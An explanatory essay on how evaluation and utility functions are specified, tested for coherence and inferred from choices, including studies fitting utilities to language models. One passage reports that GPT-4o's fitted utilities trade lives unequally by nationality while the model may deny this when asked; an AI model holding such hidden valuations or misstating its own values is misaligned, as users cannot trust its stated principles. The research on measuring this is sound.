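# How an agent's evaluation function is specified, made more coherent over time, and judged from outside

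## What an evaluation function is and what it means for one to be coherent

An evaluation function is the rule by which an agent scores or ranks outcomes, states or actions when it decides what to do. The agent may be a person, a committee or a computer program. The rule may be an explicit formula or just a steady habit of favouring some things over others. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study such rules, mostly under other names, and much of their work concerns whether the rules are coherent, meaning internally consistent.

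The simplest examples come from programs that play board games. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) begins with an ideal function f(P), which returns +1 if the player can force a win from position P, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A machine with this function could play perfectly by computing f for every position it can legally move to and choosing the highest. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has a short rule for computing f. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move loses if the opponent plays correctly. No such simple rule is known for chess. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines of play from the opening position, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

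Shannon therefore settled for an approximation. For each side, the program counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs any other gain. The program takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total from its own. It looks some moves ahead, assumes the opponent will choose replies that lower the score, and plays the move with the highest worst-case score. In his illustration, three possible moves have worst cases of +1, -7 and -6, so the program plays the first. He offered several of the weights as rough guesses (later programs learned theirs from play), and he warned that the formula is meaningless halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for a single move.

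The score that a game-playing program gives a position is a proxy for the result of the game, and it can be inaccurate. The program prefers one position to another because the first has a higher score. People usually start with preferences, and any scores have to be derived from those.

### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". The agent may strictly prefer one option or be indifferent, holding X and Y equally good. A preference relation is the collection of all an agent's comparisons over some set of options.

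Suppose a flood-relief planner has money for one of three plans: repairing the levee (L), evacuating a district (E) or stocking supplies (S). She prefers L to E because a sound levee lets people stay in their homes, E to S because nobody drowns in an empty district, and S to L because supplies are cheap and will keep for the next flood. Each judgment sounds sensible by itself, but it is impossible to give each plan a number u so that the better plan always gets the higher one. The first two preferences require u(L) > u(E) and u(E) > u(S), so u(L) > u(S), while the third requires u(S) > u(L). Her ranking also gives her no best plan to choose, since for every plan there is another that she likes better. She might even pay a little for each swap around the circle, which is the basic idea of the "money pump" argument against such preferences.

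Her preferences are complete but not transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then the agent finds A at least as good as C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), for a finite set of options, a function that gives higher numbers to preferred options exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

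Such numbers represent only an order, though. A colleague of the planner who ranks L first, E second and S last could label them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. An order is not enough for decisions under risk, where the natural approach is to average over the possible outcomes. An even chance of options labelled 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options labelled 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead of the first.

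To get numbers that can bear averaging, one asks the colleague about gambles. Let the best plan, L, have the value 1 and the worst, S, the value 0. Offer her E for certain, or else a gamble that delivers L with probability p and S otherwise. When p is 0.95 she takes the gamble; when it is 0.3 she keeps E. Suppose that at p = 0.7 she is indifferent. Then E has the same value as the gamble:

u(E) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

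A utility function, in the strict sense, assigns each outcome a number such that the agent's choices maximise expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

The calculation assumes that she values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what conditions her preferences must meet for this to hold. They added two conditions on gambles to completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that if E lies between L and S in her ranking, then some gamble between L and S is exactly as good to her as E. Independence means that the part two gambles have in common doesn't affect her preference between them. If she likes L at least as much as E, then she likes "a 60% chance of L, otherwise S" at least as much as "a 60% chance of E, otherwise S", and the same holds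 for any other probability and any other shared alternative.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, and that this function is unique except for its scale and zero point. The colleague's values of 0, 0.7 and 1 could equally be 20, 27 and 30, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In both versions E sits seven tenths of the way from worst to best, and that proportion is what matters. "L is twice as good as E" has no meaning on such a scale. The numbers also can't be compared between people, because another planner could give the same three values while finding all three plans dreadful.

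The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read this. We can treat utilities as basic, so that they settle what the agent ought to prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive utilities from them. On the second reading, the theorem shows only that the colleague chooses as if she had a number in her head. Shannon's program, by contrast, does compute its score.

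A reward function instead gives a number at each step of an agent's activity, and the agent is meant to maximise the sum. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward one step later is multiplied by a fraction γ, and one two steps later by γ². Suppose repairing the levee yields -3 in the first year and 2 in each of the next two, while stocking supplies yields 0.1 in each of the three years. With γ = 0.9, the levee totals -3 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 0.42, against 0.271 for supplies. With γ = 0.5, the totals are -1.5 and 0.175, so stocking supplies ranks higher. The discount is therefore part of the evaluation, along with the rewards. In chess, if the only reward is an undiscounted +1, 0 or -1 at the end of the game, Shannon's exact f(P) is the total still to come when both sides play perfectly.

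### How firm the four conditions are

Each of the four rules can be disputed. Completeness, for example, rules out having no view on whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but many philosophers see nothing irrational in having no view. A common fallback, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to accept incomplete preferences as long as the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses get completeness automatically, since a person in front of two options will end up with one of them, but they can no longer distinguish having a preference from having no view.

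Continuity seems wrong to people who say that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10. The usual reply is that they would accept a small chance of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of the same people would rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets than $2,400 on 34. If the utility of nothing is 0, their first choice implies 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500), and their second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, yet they do not look foolish, because the one bad ticket in the first gamble would leave people with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. It is still an open question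 whether giving weight to that is a mistake or a legitimate concern that the theory leaves out. The flood planner's cycle is harder to defend, but the philosopher Larry Temkin, among others, argues that if a different feature properly decides each comparison, there is no reason to expect the results to form a consistent ranking.

Researchers now use the same conditions to test language models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of choices based on the four axioms and measured the share of each model's decisions that complied. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering consistently complied more often than models that answered at once. Compliance fell modestly when the researchers pushed a model towards an emotion such as fear, either through the prompt or by altering its internal activations, and it fell further as the push grew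 stronger. In tasks whose instructions set no clear goal, the researchers checked only whether the model had a coherent preference, regardless of what it preferred.

### Four kinds of coherence

So far we have considered only coherence among choices, meaning whether an agent's preferences over options fit together. Even this depends on how we describe the options. The planner could say that "repairing the levee when we might have evacuated" and "repairing the levee when we might have bought supplies" are different options, which would remove the cycle from her preferences. The philosopher John Broome similarly holds that context belongs in an option's description if it changes what the option is like for the agent. But if any difference may count, the standard of coherence no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

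Coherence between principles and judgments about particular cases is separate from satisfying the axioms. Suppose the colleague believes each dollar should go where it saves the most lives, but is sure that a nursing home should come before a street where the same money would save more people. Her ranking of the two plans may satisfy every axiom and still conflict with her principle. She could revise either the ranking or the principle. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's judgments and principles have come to agree.

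An agent can also be coherent at each moment but incoherent over time. If the colleague ranks L above E in spring and E above L in autumn, with no news about the river in between, each ranking may be flawless, but acting on both will still waste a half-built levee. This differs from changing her plan after an engineer's report, which changes her beliefs but not necessarily her values. Some changes in values may also be improvements. The essay *Free agents* proposes an artificial agent that assigns a number to each state of the world. The agent starts with the numbers its designer chose and revises them by its own reasoning, so it is inconsistent over time by design.

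Coherence can also mean that an agent's choices match what it says it values. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general prompts, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in detailed scenarios. The gap between the two is hard to measure because most tests force a choice between two answers, so a model with no view is recorded as having a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions brought models' stated rankings substantially closer to their forced choices in scenarios. But when neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios too, many models kept answering "depends" or "equal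 preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. At least part of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from the form of the question.

An agent can have some of these kinds of coherence without the others. The planner could keep her cyclic preferences for twenty years, state them at every meeting and always act on them. She would be consistent over time and her actions would match her words, but no assignment of numbers to the options would fit her preferences.

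### Why coherent values can still be bad

If the colleague's preferences satisfy the four axioms, they still do when every preference is reversed, so that S is best and L is worst. The utility function that represents the reversed preferences is -u. An official who wants to save the district and one with exactly the opposite preferences can therefore both satisfy the axioms. Similarly, a chess program that maximises -f is completely consistent, even though it will throw away its queen.

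The other kinds of coherence don't make an evaluation function correct either. An official who thinks that only homeowners' losses matter can apply that principle in every verdict, hold to it for life, and state it publicly. *Free agents* describes a robot whose programmers give it the rule that once it has seen yellow, it shall believe yellow to be the most important colour. An internal monitor compares the robot's actions with its beliefs about value and overwrites the rules that produced any conflicting action. Eventually the robot chooses yellow shoes over red ones because of its beliefs about value. Its actions now match its stated values, but that doesn't make yellow any more important.

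Most decision theorists do not claim that their axioms determine which desires are appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which "sets aside" that question. Some theorists want to limit what an agent may reasonably care about, but those limits are additions to the axioms and need their own argument.

Incoherence can still be evidence of error. Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. If he is right, and the planner's preferences are judgments about which plan is better, then at least one of her three judgments is false, though the cycle does not show which. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of them, which gives L over E over S, E over S over L, or S over L over E. All three orders are coherent, and each puts a different plan on top. Suppose the correct order is L, E, S. Then only one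 comparison in her cycle is wrong, S over L. If she breaks the cycle by reversing L over E, her ranking becomes consistent but has two comparisons wrong.

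## Ways of writing an evaluation function down

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which numbers can represent an agent's preferences over gambles. Someone writing down an evaluation function must still decide what to assign the numbers to, such as final outcomes, statements about the world, single steps of an activity, or each of several values separately. Each choice makes some values easy to express and others impossible.

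### Utility over outcomes

The most familiar form assigns a number to each outcome, as the flood planner's colleague did when she gave the levee, evacuation and supplies the values 1, 0.7 and 0. What this form can express depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the state of the district on the last day of the year, then evacuating people with their consent scores the same as dragging them out at night, provided they end up in the same places. If an outcome is a whole history, the two can get different scores.

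If utility functions can score whole histories, some utility function fits any behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The natural explanation is that she values an apple more than an orange, but her purchases fit equally well with a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to every other. Some utility functions are also too hard to compute. Someone could value a road network by whether it allows a round trip through every town below a certain cost, but checking this for a large network could take impossibly long.

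Some aims can't be expressed even by scoring histories. Suppose the planner wants at least an even chance that the district stays dry and doesn't care about anything above that. If dry histories score higher than flooded ones, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 50%. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, show that no scoring of histories can express this kind of threshold. They also point out that some rankings with strict priorities, where no amount of money makes up for any extra risk to life, can't be represented by a single number.

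### Utility over propositions

In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out a form that assigns utility to propositions, such as "we repair the levee", "the river rises in March" or "nobody drowns", and so needs no separate list of outcomes. Acts, states of the world and consequences are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) adopts this framework because the agent can always split a proposition into more detailed ones, so it never has to settle on a final description of how things might turn out.

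The central rule is averaging. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Let A be "we repair the levee and it holds", with probability 0.3 and utility 10, and let B be "we repair the levee and it fails", with probability 0.1 and utility -6. "We repair the levee" is the same as "A or B", so its utility is the average of the two utilities weighted by probability, (3 - 0.6) / 0.4 = 6. This average always lies between the utilities of A and B, closer to the utility of the more probable one.

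If an engineer then reports that a repaired levee is as likely to fail as to hold, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.2. The utility of repairing falls to (2 - 1.2) / 0.4 = 2, even though the planner values sound and broken levees as she did before. Utilities in this form mix beliefs with values, so two people who care about the same things can disagree about nearly every one.

The formula also treats an act as evidence about the world. Suppose councils mostly repair levees in years when forecasters expect heavy rain. Learning that a council is repairing its levee then raises the probability of a flood, which lowers the utility of "we repair the levee", even though repairs don't cause rain. The same happens with the planner's own choice if she hasn't seen the forecast and treats her decision as the same kind of evidence. Many decision theorists reject the formula as a guide to action for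 this reason, because they want to score an act only by its effects. The formula also requires her to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still choosing among them. London and Mohseni regard this as an advantage, since an agent may be unsure which detailed version of an act it will end up performing.

### Reward at each step

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Researchers in the field usually require a reward function to be Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

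*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the task a designer has in mind from the reward she writes to convey it. A task can be a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. The paper shows that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but the reward for a step east can't depend on whether the last step was also east.

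A smaller example of theirs reduces the problem to two inequalities. In flood-relief terms, a crew alternates for ever between two gates and can either pump or lay sandbags at each. Its orders are to use one method at the first gate and the other method at the second, and it doesn't matter which goes where. Let x(pump) and x(bags) be the total discounted reward that each method earns at the first gate, and y(pump) and y(bags) the same for the second. Pumping at the first gate and laying bags at the second has to beat pumping at both:

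x(pump) + y(bags) > x(pump) + y(pump), so y(bags) > y(pump)

Laying bags at the first gate and pumping at the second has to beat laying bags at both:

x(bags) + y(pump) > x(bags) + y(bags), so y(pump) > y(bags)

No reward satisfies both. If the state includes the method the crew used last, the designer can easily express the orders by rewarding every change of method. So the difficulty comes as much from how we describe the state as from using rewards. Abel and colleagues didn't allow rewards to depend on the entire history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that an agent could hardly learn from them.

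They also tested how often a suitable reward exists, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer has to know where the agent will operate. But if the designer wants just one fixed policy, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that it always works to give +1 for the action the policy prescribes and -1 for any other.

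In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked what a goal must be like for rewards to express it. They treated a goal as preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. If those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over histories represents them, and we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises that utility. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

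To get a Markov reward they add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Suppose history A is better than history B by 10, and we put the same first step t in front of both. The axiom requires that the difference shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If γ(t) is 0.9, then "t, then A" is better than "t, then B" by 9. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

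u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and h is the rest of the history. A first step can therefore reduce how much the rest matters, but it can't reverse which continuation is better. The gate crew's orders require exactly such a reversal: after pumping at the first gate, bags are better at the second, and after bags, pumping is better. The theorem also lets the discount vary from step to step. As Subramani and colleagues note, reinforcement learning normally uses a constant discount, so the five axioms don't guarantee that an ordinary reward function will do.

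Goals can break the other axioms too. Suppose the planner wants to save as many lives as possible while keeping expected spending within $10 million. Plan A saves 5 lives for $10 million and plan B saves 8 for $12 million, so she chooses A. Now suppose there is an even chance that the river stays low, in which case neither plan goes ahead and nobody needs saving. She expects A to save 2.5 lives for $5 million and B to save 4 for $6 million. B is now within budget and saves more lives, so she prefers it. The chance of a low river is the same in both gambles, so by the independence axiom it shouldn't change her preference. Bowling and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that constrained goals can fall outside their account of what a goal is. The case could equally be a reason to doubt the axiom, since it is ordinary for a council to want a cap on expected spending. Subramani and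 colleagues raise the same question about the goals in their own proofs.

"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One form is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper establishes whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Many of the forms cannot express some rankings that others can.

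| Form | How it scores a policy | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Some rankings that jump when the policy changes very slightly |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Differences that occur only early on |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a true-or-false condition on the history holds | A strict ranking of three fixed courses of action in a world without chance |
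| Function of whole histories | Expected score of the history | Reaching a given probability of success and not caring about more |

The order never to leave a floodgate open overnight illustrates a jump. A crew with a one-in-a-million chance of forgetting on any night is certain to forget eventually if it works for ever. Temporal logic gives this crew 0 and a crew that never forgets 1, while discounted rewards give the two crews almost the same score. The most general form in the comparison lists which policies are better than which. It can express anything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise the most expressive forms in general. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies risk-sensitive and "modal" goals that Markovian rewards also cannot express. Modal goals concern what could happen as well as what does, such as keeping an escape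 road open even if nobody ends up using it.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Every form so far requires complete preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals that involve incomparable options or values without a common measure.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann published a utility theory without completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of options. A simple way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, where one option counts as better than another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose the colleague can't decide how much it matters that people stay in their homes. One of her functions gives the levee, evacuation and supplies the values 1, 0.7 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 1 and 0. Supplies rank last in both, so she prefers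 either of the other plans to supplies. She has no preference between the levee and evacuation, because the two functions rank them in opposite orders.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to the levee plan would make her prefer it. But raising its value by 0.05 in both functions brings it to 1.05 and 0.65, which is still ahead of evacuation on the first function and behind on the second, so she continues to have no preference.

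A set of evaluation functions doesn't determine which of two plans an agent should pick when the functions rank them differently, and it doesn't record why they disagree. Philosophers dispute whether others can exploit an agent with such gaps in its preferences. Such a set differs from the mixtures of orderings that researchers have fitted to language models' choices, in which a single ordering, picked at random, decides each choice.

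The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a form that does record the disagreement. It scores each option separately on several values and leaves the weights of those values open. As London and Mohseni explain, Levi thought weights could be unsettled because the agent has had no time to reconcile its values, or because no unique trade-off between them exists. They add a moral reason, since some ethical theories, such as Kant's, forbid weighing the worth of people against other things even where we could. Levi's agent considers every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and may choose any option that ranks first under at least one set. If several options pass, it can use further values to choose among them.

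### The flood planner's values in two forms

We can try Levi's form on the planner with the circular preferences. She preferred the levee to evacuation for the sake of people's homes, evacuation to supplies for safety, and supplies to the levee for thrift. These scores fit her reasons:

| Plan | Homes | Safety | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Evacuation | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Supplies | 5 | 0 | 10 |

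In each pair, the two plans differ most on the value she cited. If she decides each pair by the largest difference, her preferences form the same cycle.

With the weights left open, the levee is best if only homes count, evacuation if only safety counts, and supplies if only thrift counts. Levi's rule therefore permits all three, which preserves her reasons but leaves her with no firm preference among them. The rule can still exclude other options, such as a compromise that divides the money among the three plans and scores 4 on every value. The compromise's weighted total is 4 whatever the weights. The original plans average 5 on each value, so under any weights at least one of them totals 5 or more, and the compromise is never best. A rule that excluded the compromise only if a single plan beat it under all weights would have permitted it, because each original plan scores 0 on something.

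To write her values as a single utility function, the planner has to fix the weights. With 0.4 for homes, 0.4 for safety and 0.2 for thrift, the results are

u(levee) = 4 + 2 + 0 = 6
u(evacuation) = 0 + 4 + 1 = 5
u(supplies) = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4

She now has a best plan and keeps two of her three preferences, but she has to give up preferring supplies to the levee. The totals also don't show her reasons. If a donor offered to pay for whichever plan she chose, thrift would no longer matter and the scores should change from 6, 5 and 4 to 6, 4 and 2, but nobody could work out the new scores from the old totals alone.

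### Can preferences represent values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this kind of loss is serious. They criticise assumptions common in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. These include the assumptions that people roughly maximise a utility or reward function, and that the preferences it encodes adequately represent what people value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, in part, that people's preferences have gaps. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither and still not think them equally good. They cite empirical studies that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate what people prefer. It still seems possible to write values as numbers, since a set of functions or a list of separate scores can leave some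 options unranked, and they recommend such forms themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object to relying on preferences if everyone's preferences were complete. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, while people form their preferences from reasons, often using concepts such as helpfulness, health or beauty that describe and evaluate at once. Without the reasons, we can't tell what someone would want when the options are new. Adding helpfulness to the weighted sum as one more score would still require a separate calculation to judge whether an act is helpful. That calculation has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and then whether the act made it easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each concept separately, combines the evaluations as far as the context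 allows (which may leave some options unranked), and then decides.

Economists who derive utilities from choices have a standard reply to the criticism that a utility function leaves out people's reasons, which is that the function only summarises their choices. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly treats a reward function as the syntax of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning.

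The reply seems right if the function is only used to record choices among a fixed list of options, but it is much weaker if the function will be used elsewhere. There are endless accurate summaries of the ten apples and two oranges, and they lead to different predictions about what the shopper will buy next. To pick one, we have to assume something about why she bought the fruit. The designers of an AI system that learns a reward function from people's choices and then acts on it in new situations have to make the same kind of assumption.

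The critics face difficulties too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, whereas a full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and offer little guidance on new options. Their three-stage model still needs an account of how context settles the trade-offs. One version they mention uses several rewards and a rule for combining them. Together these form a more elaborate evaluation function, which would still have to be specified.

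London and Mohseni keep numerical utilities but treat them as provisional, since an agent may later distinguish versions of an option that it had lumped together. They require the agent's current utility for an option to equal the utility it expects to assign, on average, after looking more closely. The colleague's 0.7 for evacuation would then be her best estimate of a later judgment, and revising it would not mean she had been irrational to use it.

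## Inferring an evaluation function from an agent's choices

The flood planner's colleague could answer questions about gambles, and her answers gave evacuation a value of 0.7. Often, though, we only have a record of what an agent chose. The record rarely fits a ranking exactly, because people and language models sometimes answer the same question differently. The usual methods assume that the agent has a fixed score for each option and that the inconsistencies are noise.

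### Fitting scores to choices

Suppose we ask the colleague to choose between two plans at a time, 100 times for each pair. She picks the levee over evacuation 73 times and evacuation over supplies 88 times. We give each plan i a score θ(i), and assume that her chance of choosing one plan over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The Bradley–Terry model uses this formula:

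P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ(i) - θ(j)))

Two options with equal scores are each chosen 50% of the time. The higher-scoring option is chosen 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Scores of 3 for the levee, 2 for evacuation and 0 for supplies therefore reproduce her choices. When there are many options, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

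The scores also predict that she will choose the levee over supplies about 95 times in 100, though we haven't asked her to compare those two. If she chose it only 60 times, the model would be wrong about her. Researchers test a fit in the same way. They leave out some of the choices and fit scores to the rest. The held-out accuracy is the share of the left-out choices that the scores predict correctly.

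In the Thurstone model, each option's score varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and the agent picks the option with the higher score. Like other random utility models, it assumes that each option has one underlying score and that choices vary only through independent noise.

Only differences between scores matter, so giving supplies a score of 0 was arbitrary. The unit of the scores comes from how often the agent contradicts itself, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method it comes from the agent's attitude to gambles. If the colleague started answering more carefully and picked her usual favourites 88 and 98 times instead of 73 and 88, her fitted scores would double, even if she cared about the plans exactly as much as before. If she never contradicted herself, the scores would grow without limit and we could recover only her ranking.

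### A utility function for a language model

Language models suit this method because a researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone models to the choices of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and showed the options in both orders. Since 500 descriptions make almost 125,000 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about next, favouring options with similar scores and few comparisons so far.

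The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in more capable models, with capability measured by a general-knowledge exam. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three randomly sampled options formed a cycle fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also included gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The expected utility theorem requires the two to be equal, and they came closer as capability rose. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

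Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues inferred were disturbing. For each good, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N units, then looked for quantities of different goods with equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

These results depend partly on how the researchers treated the model's tendency to pick the first option in some comparisons. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it consistently took the money, and with $1,000 it consistently took the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference in a forced choice, and they count such cases as 50–50. Their evidence is that the utilities then predict held-out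 choices much better. This reading is reasonable, and it agrees with the finding in *Mind the Gap* that forced choices can hide the absence of a view. But part of the measured coherence then comes from averaging over both orders, and a user who sees only one order would still encounter the dependence on position.

### Evidence for several orderings

A good average fit doesn't show that the remaining inconsistencies are noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether they are, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, the condition requires it to pick i over k at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The colleague picks the levee over evacuation 73% of the time and evacuation over supplies 88%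 of the time, so she must pick the levee over supplies at least 88% of the time. Any agent with one score per option and the same kind of noise on each will satisfy the condition, whatever the exact formula.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. Every model saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

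Even an agent with a single ordering will sometimes violate the condition by chance, so the researchers estimated how much violation to expect. They ranked the items by how often each one won, fitted the best rising curve to predict choice probabilities from differences in win rate, and used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices. The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

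This test assumes that the noise is the same for every option, but the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used lets some options be noisier than others. Suppose option i has the highest mean but a very wide spread, while j and k have narrow spreads, with j's mean far above k's. Then i beats k only slightly more than half the time while j beats k nearly always, which violates the condition even though each option has just one underlying score. The violations therefore don't strictly rule out the model. But even with unequal noise, one option beats another more than half the time only if its mean is higher, so the model can't produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

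Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a model has several consistent rankings and that one of them, selected at random, determines each choice. For example, breaking the flood planner's cycle in different places gave three consistent rankings: L over E over S, E over S over L, and S over L over E. An agent that follows each ranking a third of the time will pick L over E in two thirds of its choices between them, and likewise E over S and S over L. Its most frequent choices therefore form a cycle, even though each choice comes from a consistent ranking.

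Chawla and colleagues estimated how many orderings are needed to describe each model's choices by fitting mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry models, with some chance that the agent chooses at random. They report an "effective" number of orderings, which equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally. Describing people's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas took three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57.

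| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

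*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

A single ordering is enough for both Gemma models on three of the four tasks, but no model has a single ordering on all four. One ordering is also enough for OLMo on half-lives and for Qwen 3.6 on jokes and city populations, though Qwen's value for city populations is 1.11, which Chawla and colleagues treat as one ordering. On simulated data, the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five, so a value near 5 is better read as "many" than as an exact count.

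The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the half-lives and Moral Machine tasks. On half-lives, though, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and OLMo all violate strong stochastic transitivity significantly more than noise would allow. The fitted mixture gives each of them a single ordering, which can't produce such violations, so something else must cause them.

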